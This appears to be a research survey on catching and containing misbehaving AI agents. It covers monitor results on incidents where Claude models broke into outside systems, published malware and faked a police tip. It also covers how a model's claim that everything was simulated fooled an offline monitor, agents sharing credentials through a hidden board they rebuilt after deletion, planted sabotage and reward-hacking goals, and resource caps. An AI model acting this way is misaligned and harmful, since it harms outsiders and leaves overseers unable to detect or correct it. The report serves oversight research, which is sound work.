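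Anthropic ran three kinds of existing monitor over the transcripts. Two of them, the cyber classifiers and auto mode, were designed to protect users and the public in ordinary use. The third, the offline monitor, reviews the company's internal agents after they have acted.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
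| Auto mode, share of actions refused | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident, but only after the model mentioned the harm |

The cyber classifiers look best, especially since one flag is enough to end a session. If they flag 40% of turns at random, an agent has a 0.6% chance of getting through ten turns unflagged. But they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, and the written instructions for the exercise were enough to trigger them. They would have prevented the incidents by stopping the whole exercise, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

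Auto mode is a better test of whether a monitor can distinguish an assigned attack from an unauthorised one. It did poorly on the research model, possibly because that attack looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode had instructions not to block. The rule about asking the user after three refusals would have helped little. If refusals are random, the chance that any three consecutive actions are all refused is about 1 in 3,000 at a refusal rate of 7%, and almost three in ten at Mythos 5's rate of 66%. Real refusals probably cluster, so these figures are rough.

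A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Anthropic ran a limited number of resampling experiments, restarting the models from the point where auto mode refused an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again. Its changes were simple, and Anthropic expects auto mode would mostly have stopped it, but Anthropic did not test how often the model would eventually have got through.

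The offline monitor missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classified the attack as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought from the monitor's input and left the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. That was partly luck, since the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from an earlier point. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

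The live monitor that Anthropic built that summer also caught these behaviours reliably. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the company built it in response to the incidents. A test on an incident its designers had not seen would be more informative.

Misleading explanations may remain a problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A monitor should therefore judge an action by the evidence available to the agent and give little weight to the agent's excuse for it.

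An agent that works for many hours periodically replaces its older notes with a summary, which another model may write. According to Pignati, AISI found that summarising could turn a suspicion that somebody was real into a firm statement that they were part of the simulation. A monitor that starts from the latest summary will inherit the error, so it needs access to the original transcript. AISI also reports from its tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

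### Seven runs among 481 million

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

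That discovery led Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts. A first pass narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic confirmed the same four incidents and found no others as serious. One incident involved four separate runs, so the four incidents spanned seven runs in total, or about one transcript in 69 million.

With a target this rare, almost every alarm will be false unless the reviewer is extraordinarily accurate. Let p be the share of transcripts that contain an incident, d the share of those that the reviewer detects, and f the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. Then

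share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the reviewer detects every incident and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000. Among 9.2 million transcripts, it raises seven correct alarms and about 9,200 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,300 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take a person over 1,500 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one in 1.3 million harmless transcripts.

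Without the first pass, the same reviewer would have produced about 481,000 false alarms, and Claude would have had to read 52 times as many transcripts. But the first pass misses any incident that leaves none of the clues it looks for, just as the earlier search could not find incidents outside its 141,000 transcripts.

A second reviewer can cut the false alarms further. If it checks the 9,200 false alarms and is also wrong about one harmless transcript in 1,000, only about nine should remain. That works only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, and two versions of the same model may well make the same mistakes. Requiring both to agree also misses more real incidents. If each reviewer detects 90% of them and their misses are unrelated, together they will confirm only 81%.

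The people who review flags also make mistakes. Anthropic's staff dismissed correct flags on training tasks, where problems were far more common than one in a million.

### How long discovery took

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

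Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented witness statement through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for those prohibited actions might also have allowed the statement. Stan's trade press article *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) also mentions visa forms.

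Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the statement on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it in its own logs on 28 September. The police had treated the message as spam and had not investigated it, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By then Anthropic had already published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts, in which it reported finding no further cases of similar or worse severity. That finding remains accurate, but a search for serious intrusions does not establish that nothing else went wrong.

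The dates of Anthropic's first three incidents come from the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
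| Anthropic's first three incidents | April to July 2026 | July 2026 | Up to nearly four months |
| False statement to the police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Up to three days |

A live alarm revealed only one of the cases, and that case had the shortest delay. Anthropic found its first three incidents by looking for them after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken even longer to find them.

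OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that the company's agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used an internal software store as a message board. Scientific American reports that the agents exchanged credentials and assignments there over several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating. A monitor that judges one agent at a time may miss this kind of coordination, because a single message can look harmless without the replies.

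Detecting misbehaviour within days instead of months would still be too late to prevent many harms. The operators of the public repository removed Mythos 5's malicious software in less than an hour, far sooner than Anthropic learned of it. By then, 15 systems had installed it, and one had leaked credentials that the model then used. Only a monitor that acted before the software was published could have prevented this. By the time of its October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

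### Reading users' conversations

Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. Keeping records of its own tests for months requires little more than storage. After a model's release, though, the transcripts also contain what users wrote, so a company that keeps them longer holds more private material.

Monitoring a model for misbehaviour can also expose what users tell it. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks. In one, the user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either report, so users cannot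 know what would lead to one.

Some such reports may prevent serious violence, but even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes will flag some innocent people. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a million, strangers will read 100 innocent conversations every day. Some of those users may have been describing a novel, a nightmare or a fear about themselves. People who expect strangers to read their conversations may also stop asking for help.

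Developers can reduce this problem by separating the two purposes. A monitor of the model's conduct can check the commands an agent runs and its claims about its work, and it usually needs to show a reviewer only the part of the transcript around an alarm. OpenAI limited its deployment simulations to users who had agreed to let the company use their data. That rule suits later reviews in which people read conversations to learn how a model behaves, but not a monitor that blocks dangerous actions, since an agent can do harm in anyone's account.

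## Finding out what a system is trying to do

A monitor can record that an agent attacked a stranger's computer, but the record may not show whether the agent mistook the computer for part of an exercise or knew it was real and carried on. Developers who plan to relax a system's limits as they come to understand its goals have to tell these cases apart. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to do so reliably.

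### What it means to attribute a goal

Attributing a goal to a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it picks actions likely to bring about a particular result, given what it believes. People do this easily with animals, because they can safely guess that a dog wants food and work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and that researchers still disagree about whether models have drives at all.

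A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at g and counts harm to a real company as a cost of h. If it gives a probability p that the company is real, it attacks when

g > p × h

An attack therefore shows only that h/g is less than 1/p. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance its target is real could care 99 times as much about the harm as about its task and still attack. At 90%, it could care at most about 1.1 times as much about the harm. Models may not weigh harm against their task in this way, but a careful agent that wrongly believes its target is fake can still do the same thing as a careless agent that knows it is real. *Model Incrimination* makes the similar point that confusion can lead to the same harmful act as bad intentions.

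Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test, a supposed employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission, and it refused, as a trustworthy model would. In its chain of thought, it noted that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust and more autonomy for sabotage later. Anyone who saw only the refusal might have taken it as a reason to relax the limits.

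Failures can also mislead observers, since a system may have a goal but be unable to achieve it. Arghal and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate simple mazes to a marked square. In some mazes they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. An observer might conclude that the model was trying to collect keys, or that it had misjudged what the key was for. The researchers also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and found that it contained a rough map of the maze. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so at least some of its mistakes may have come from errors in the map.

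Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal by calculating which rewards would best explain its behaviour. In principle, an observer can identify the goal if the agent pursues it perfectly and the observer can design new situations in which to test the agent. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. Even so, testing an agent in new situations is more useful than watching it in old ones, because researchers can choose cases in which two possible goals would lead to different actions.

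### Stable goals or changing tendencies

On one view, training leaves a model with a few lasting goals that it pursues across situations. Muehlhauser expected this of advanced systems in his 2012 debate with Wang. To understand such a model, developers would have to identify its goals and use them to predict what it does in untested situations, especially where its goals conflict with its instructions.

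On the other view, a model has only tendencies, which its instructions, its role and its own earlier actions can strengthen or weaken. There may be no underlying goal to find. Developers would understand such a model once they knew which features of a situation change its behaviour, and by how much, across the situations where people will use it. This understanding is more limited, and it gives less reason to trust the model in new situations.

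Some evidence favours the second view. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's research software, with opportunities to scheme. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when their instructions urged them to be more goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. Scheming for a hidden goal is little evidence of what the models learned in training, since the instructions had just given them that goal.

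Behaviour that changes with the situation can still come from one stable goal. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi often added a warning to the email, but how often depended on who would receive it: 88% of the time for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A wish to protect people whose money is at stake predicts those numbers better than a general wish to expose wrongdoing, and it could be a lasting goal. The two views disagree about whether some short description of this kind will keep predicting behaviour as the situations multiply.

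### Four incidents and a withdrawn explanation

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its four cybersecurity incidents is an unusually detailed attempt to find out why models did something harmful. In each case, a Claude model had to find secret information in a simulated network that was accidentally connected to the internet. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

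Mythos 5 published malicious software, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company instead of its fictional namesake, downloading users' records and deleting an account. The research model lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into a stranger's system. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the testing software kept the task running, and it eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

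In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real.

Anthropic withdrew the first explanation in September. It said that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now says that the models read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they recklessly pursued the task even when they might cause harm. It found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

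The new explanation is based on several methods that can fail in different ways. Anthropic applied them mainly to the first three incidents. It was judging its own products, but it has also given METR wide access to investigate independently.

### Reading what the models wrote

Taken at face value, Mythos 5's chain of thought supports the July explanation. Anthropic checked how the model described the results of its actions. It treated them as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether they were real in 27%. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of cases. After one of these, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. One action later, it had reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation.

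Anthropic showed each result separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 to find out how clear the evidence was. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The gap was smaller for the research model, which recognised 31% of the evidence as real while deciding whether its surroundings were simulated, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

The gap is good evidence that something in the transcript distorted the models' judgement, but part of the distortion was reasonable. The fresh copies hadn't seen the instructions, which said there was no internet access. A person whose employer had told them the same thing would also need more convincing. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse for treating the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged.

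Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because the model wrote plainly that it had found a real website with real users. It assumed the site belonged to the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise's network. Its mistake was about what it had permission to do, and an investigator who looked only for a false belief that the site was simulated would have missed it.

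### Asking the models

Anthropic also cut the transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and collected many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting the real world. Fewer than 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%. Evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime, so the model seems to have become more confident that it was doing no harm as it put more work into the plan.

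Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told the question was a private note that no operator would see. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and said everything was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

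A model can give the answer that a question suggests. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. The follow-up question strongly hints at the right answer, so the admission doesn't show that Opus 4.7 knew this during the attack. It does show that the model could work this out when prompted, though it almost never raised the matter unprompted.

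Anthropic says it trusts reading a model's chain of thought and asking the model questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting what models write. That experience is a reason to expect fewer misreadings, but it doesn't make the models' accounts of themselves any more accurate.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling relies less on a model's account of itself. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, change something the model has seen, rerun the model from there many times and count how often it repeats the behaviour. If the model attacks only because it believes its target is simulated, it should stop when given good evidence that the target is real.

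| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet was real | Mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often, near 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that a system was real | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Still engaged with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
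| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | Engaged in 23% of runs, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | Stopped engaging |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopped in no runs, compared with 5.5% |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real | Stopped in every run |

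None of the simplest explanations fits these results. Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer doubt that the system was real, so it wasn't indifferent to harm. But much stronger doubts that it was in a simulation barely changed what it did, so a sincere belief in the simulation can't explain its behaviour either. In terms of the earlier calculation, it behaved as if h were somewhat larger than g, and only near-certainty of harm outweighed the task. Permission changed what Opus 4.7 did, while proof that the company existed had almost no effect.

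Resampling also overturned the reassuring conclusion about the research model. When restarted at the point where it had originally recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same runs repeatedly failed to stop for the same reason, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

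When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every run within four turns of losing its target. A developer who saw only the original transcript might have inferred a much stronger drive to win.

Another experiment gives some support to the view that models have changing tendencies. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The other two models showed the same pattern. A tendency to continue whatever is already under way might fade or return within three turns, but a lasting goal of obeying the operator, or of winning at any cost, would not obviously do so.

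Aditya and Gerson also found that changing the evidence was by far the best way to test an explanation. Kimi's stated reasons for warning investors helped little because it gave many at once. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the warnings from 65% to 35%, much more than any other single change, although ethics wasn't the reason Kimi cited most often. The rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Changing one thing at a time also missed some causes. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the stronger reasons were removed.

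Resampling is limited because one edit can change several things. For example, a notice that forbids access also makes a website look more real. Anthropic's reruns also began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more. Another model invented the later results. Aditya and Gerson found that DeepSeek R1 deceived people in one test largely to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.

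Experts can still disagree after such experiments. Aditya and Gerson suggested that ambiguous instructions fully explained why OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a test. In a comment on *Why did my model do that*, a researcher familiar with earlier work on o3 strongly disagreed, citing a more thorough set of experiments in which the consequences for the model also mattered. The o3 study was a side investigation that the pair had not pursued rigorously. Still, the dispute shows that the conclusion can depend heavily on which alternative explanations investigators test. It is easy to accept that a model was merely confused, particularly for a company that wants to release it.

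### Examining internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns these numbers into readable text. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first sees the activations at one point and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards them for reducing the error, which the researchers report as

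share recovered = 1 − reconstruction error / total variation

The finished tools recovered 60–80%. A description that allows such a good reconstruction must carry a lot of information about the activations, but the training doesn't require its sentences to be true. The tool often invents details. For example, it may name a king that a text about Korean history never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring words.

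One of the tool's best results concerns a possible goal. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the reward did appear in the tool's descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. This is stronger evidence than a description alone because the edit changed the behaviour in the predicted direction, but it is a toy case, and Opus 4.6's behaviour on that prompt was brittle.

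The tool can also provide evidence that a suspicious act was more innocent than it looked. In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. Signs of deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so it had probably noticed the mismatch without planning to hide it. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this account.

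The internal evidence was weaker for the incidents. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that something was real. Of its 2,430 answers to questions that denied any harm, only 4% had descriptions that mentioned building a justification for continuing. Those descriptions may be innocent, since the model was in fact writing an argument that it could continue. Anthropic treats the results as suggestive at most. They are consistent with the resampling, but could not show on their own that Mythos 5 knew what it was doing.

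### Looking for the cause in training

If developers can find the training examples that taught a model to do something, they can explain the behaviour without relying on an interpretation of the model's mind. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

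Anthropic found no such source for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4% of its training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic thinks training wasn't directly encouraging the habit. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by arguing that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks with no legitimate solution.

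In those tasks, the surroundings really were simulated. A model that spends most of its training in simulations may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would help explain why Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, but not why it kept going when that belief became doubtful.

Anthropic found a kind of training that reduces the problem. It had built training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. It later trained another version from the same checkpoint with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new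 version. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The comparison shows that such training helps, but it doesn't show what caused the biased reasoning.

### Repeating the behaviour in a simulation

A handful of transcripts can't show how common a tendency is, so Anthropic used an automated auditor to build simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

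The successors are clearly better than Mythos 5 but no better than some older models. Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 scored 22%. Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than a stage in steady progress, which fits Anthropic's view that something about its training was unusual. The improvement was larger in a separate test of whether models would try to break out of a sandbox to finish a coding task. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

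Whenever a model did severe harm in the simulated exercises, it had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The count of severe harms includes models that attacked because they recognised the simulation, which may be harmless elsewhere, and models biased towards believing they are in a simulation, which may do harm elsewhere too. As with other automated audits, the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how they behave in ordinary use.

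Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried it out, but a model from its earlier research on hackable training tasks did so in 38% of runs.

### Searching for a goal that researchers planted

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 was trying to do, so researchers can't use its case to measure how often these methods reach the right answer. They need a model whose goal they already know. Marks and colleagues created one in 2025 and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to find it.

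Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its goal. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make. For example, they supposedly rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate and answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this.

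To win, the teams had to discover what connected the model's odd habits. Adding chocolate to unlikely recipes was one such habit, and the underlying goal was to get high scores from the reward model by exploiting its known errors. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This is a good result for a model trained to hide its goal, but four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. The training data also included a fictional study describing the goal, a clue that would not exist if the goal had emerged by accident.

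AI agents have since played the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so running many agents helped much less than their number suggests.

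Searching the training data was crucial in that work, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their description tool could identify the goal without doing so. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, examined its activations and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models. The tool had learned from ordinary text, without the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation and so probably inherited some of its knowledge. It also had to read the right part of the network, since a version that read activations from a later stage of processing mentioned individual habits but not what connected them.

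Other internal tools have been less helpful. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator one of five such tools at a time. On the easiest models, its success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools and 40.2% when it could only chat. On models with the stricter training against confessing, its average was three to four percentage points lower with a tool than without one.

Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade detection, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher had two hours to study the results of about 2,100 automated audits, and classified all five models correctly. He gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of having been trained to sabotage.

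The automated auditor exposed only one of the three models by itself. It usually flagged the damning transcripts from the other two, including some in which the model stated outright that it wanted to sabotage Anthropic, but it left them out of its overall report. Its average scores didn't reveal these two models either, because all five models misbehaved in small ways and the important transcripts were a few among thousands. The researcher identified the two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

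## Limiting what a system can reach, spend and copy

Developers can restrict what a system is able to do before they understand its goals. A spending limit, for example, stops a confused agent and a hostile one at the same point.

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) listed simple properties for the first systems in his scaffolding strategy. As in his earlier proposals, these systems should keep to specified hardware and resources and not improve themselves in uncontrolled ways. They should also not replicate on their own. An engineer can check properties like these without defining harm. Omohundro admitted that safety is harder to specify for systems that engage directly with the world, and he left those systems for later. Today's agents browse websites and write to strangers from their first day of use, so developers also have to limit whom an agent can contact and what it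 can change.

### The resources and their caps

The table lists the main resources, a common way to cap each, and something the cap can miss.

| Resource | How developers can cap it | What the cap can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A fixed share of named machines | Work the agent runs on other people's machines |
| Running time | A timer that ends the run | Damage in the first few seconds |
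| Money | A budget for each run and for all runs together | Harmful actions that cost nothing |
| Network access | A list of permitted addresses | Harm through a permitted address |
| Credentials (passwords and keys) | Keys that work only for the current task | Keys the agent finds elsewhere |
| Stored memory | A clean start for every task | Notes the agent leaves outside its sandbox |
| Number of copies | An outside program that starts and counts them | Copies the agent starts through another service |
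| Contact between copies | Separate storage and network connections | Any service the copies share |

Even limits on time and money, which look like the easiest to set, need some care. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for its free testing software, Inspect, explains how to cap a run's time, its cost in dollars, the amount of text the model processes and the number of replies it writes. One example allows 15 minutes and another allows $2. When a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as a failure.

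Testers can also limit working time, which excludes time the agent spends waiting, such as for a person to approve an action. Inspect can't detect all background work, so a run may last much longer than its working limit. AISI therefore advises testers to always set a limit on clock time as well.

A budget must also cover everything the agent can start. In Docker's agent software, the spending limit applies to each session separately. If the limit is 50 cents, an agent that can open 1,000 sessions can spend $500. The number of sessions therefore also needs a cap that the agent cannot change.

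An agent with a key to the service that runs its model may be able to multiply by starting more sessions there, without stealing the model's parameters. The copies can then divide up a task and share what they learn, unless developers prevent contact between them. Separate sandboxes may not be enough to prevent it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure.

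### Limiting what a system learns and remembers

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed limiting a system's knowledge as well as its actions. He considered a future in which AI systems can improve other AI systems but nobody understands how they work inside. He suggested having such a system produce the most compact program that can still learn. This program would contain very little knowledge of the world, because knowledge takes up space and a good learner can acquire it later, just as infants can learn any language without being born with a vocabulary.

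Developers would then control and record everything they taught the system, which Drexler called knowledge metering. They might train one copy to design aircraft without teaching it any politics or human language. After each task they would return it to a saved checkpoint, so it would keep nothing it had learned. They would combine several narrow specialists to handle larger problems.

Drexler recognised two weaknesses in the scheme. It can be extremely hard to judge what a capable system might infer from the facts it has, and specialist systems that are each safe might together have the general, dangerous abilities that the scheme was meant to prevent.

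Knowledge metering is poorly suited to today's language models because they learn about people, politics and computer security from the huge amount of text in their first stage of training. Returning to a checkpoint suits them much better. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so deleting its notes, files and conversation removes most of what it could carry into the next task. Starting every task from the same state also makes the model's behaviour more consistent and its mistakes easier to study.

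The reset works only if the agent has nowhere else to store information. In AISI's July tests, later agents used the accounts and instructions that one agent had left online as a shared memory. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) says that the hardware must also return to a clean state, so an agent should never be able to rewrite the hardware's built-in software.

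Forgetting everything also makes an assistant less useful on a long project. As a compromise, Drexler proposed that his engineering system keep a catalogue of finished designs, saved in a standard format for later reuse, and discard everything else it had learned from the work.

### Why the cap should be outside the model

Telling an agent what not to do is the easiest way to limit it, but agents often take more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a tool with less access would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

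One possible explanation is that the models don't know how much access each tool provides. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by adding that information to the tools' descriptions. Models became less likely to choose tools with excessive access too early, and irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. But after a tool failed, the added information often only delayed the switch to a more powerful one. Combining it with an instruction to use the least access worked better, though the paper still recommends enforcing limits from outside the model.

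A cap is also most needed when something fails. Two of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents broke into outside systems after losing contact with their assigned targets. Reminding a model of its limits helped less after the model had taken only three more turns, so developers can't rely on an instruction to keep it within those limits throughout a long run.

Limits can be enforced from outside a model because the model only produces text. When an agent runs a command, another program reads the request and carries it out. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. A program outside the sandbox can count an agent's actions, refuse some of them or end the run, regardless of the agent's reasoning about its permissions.

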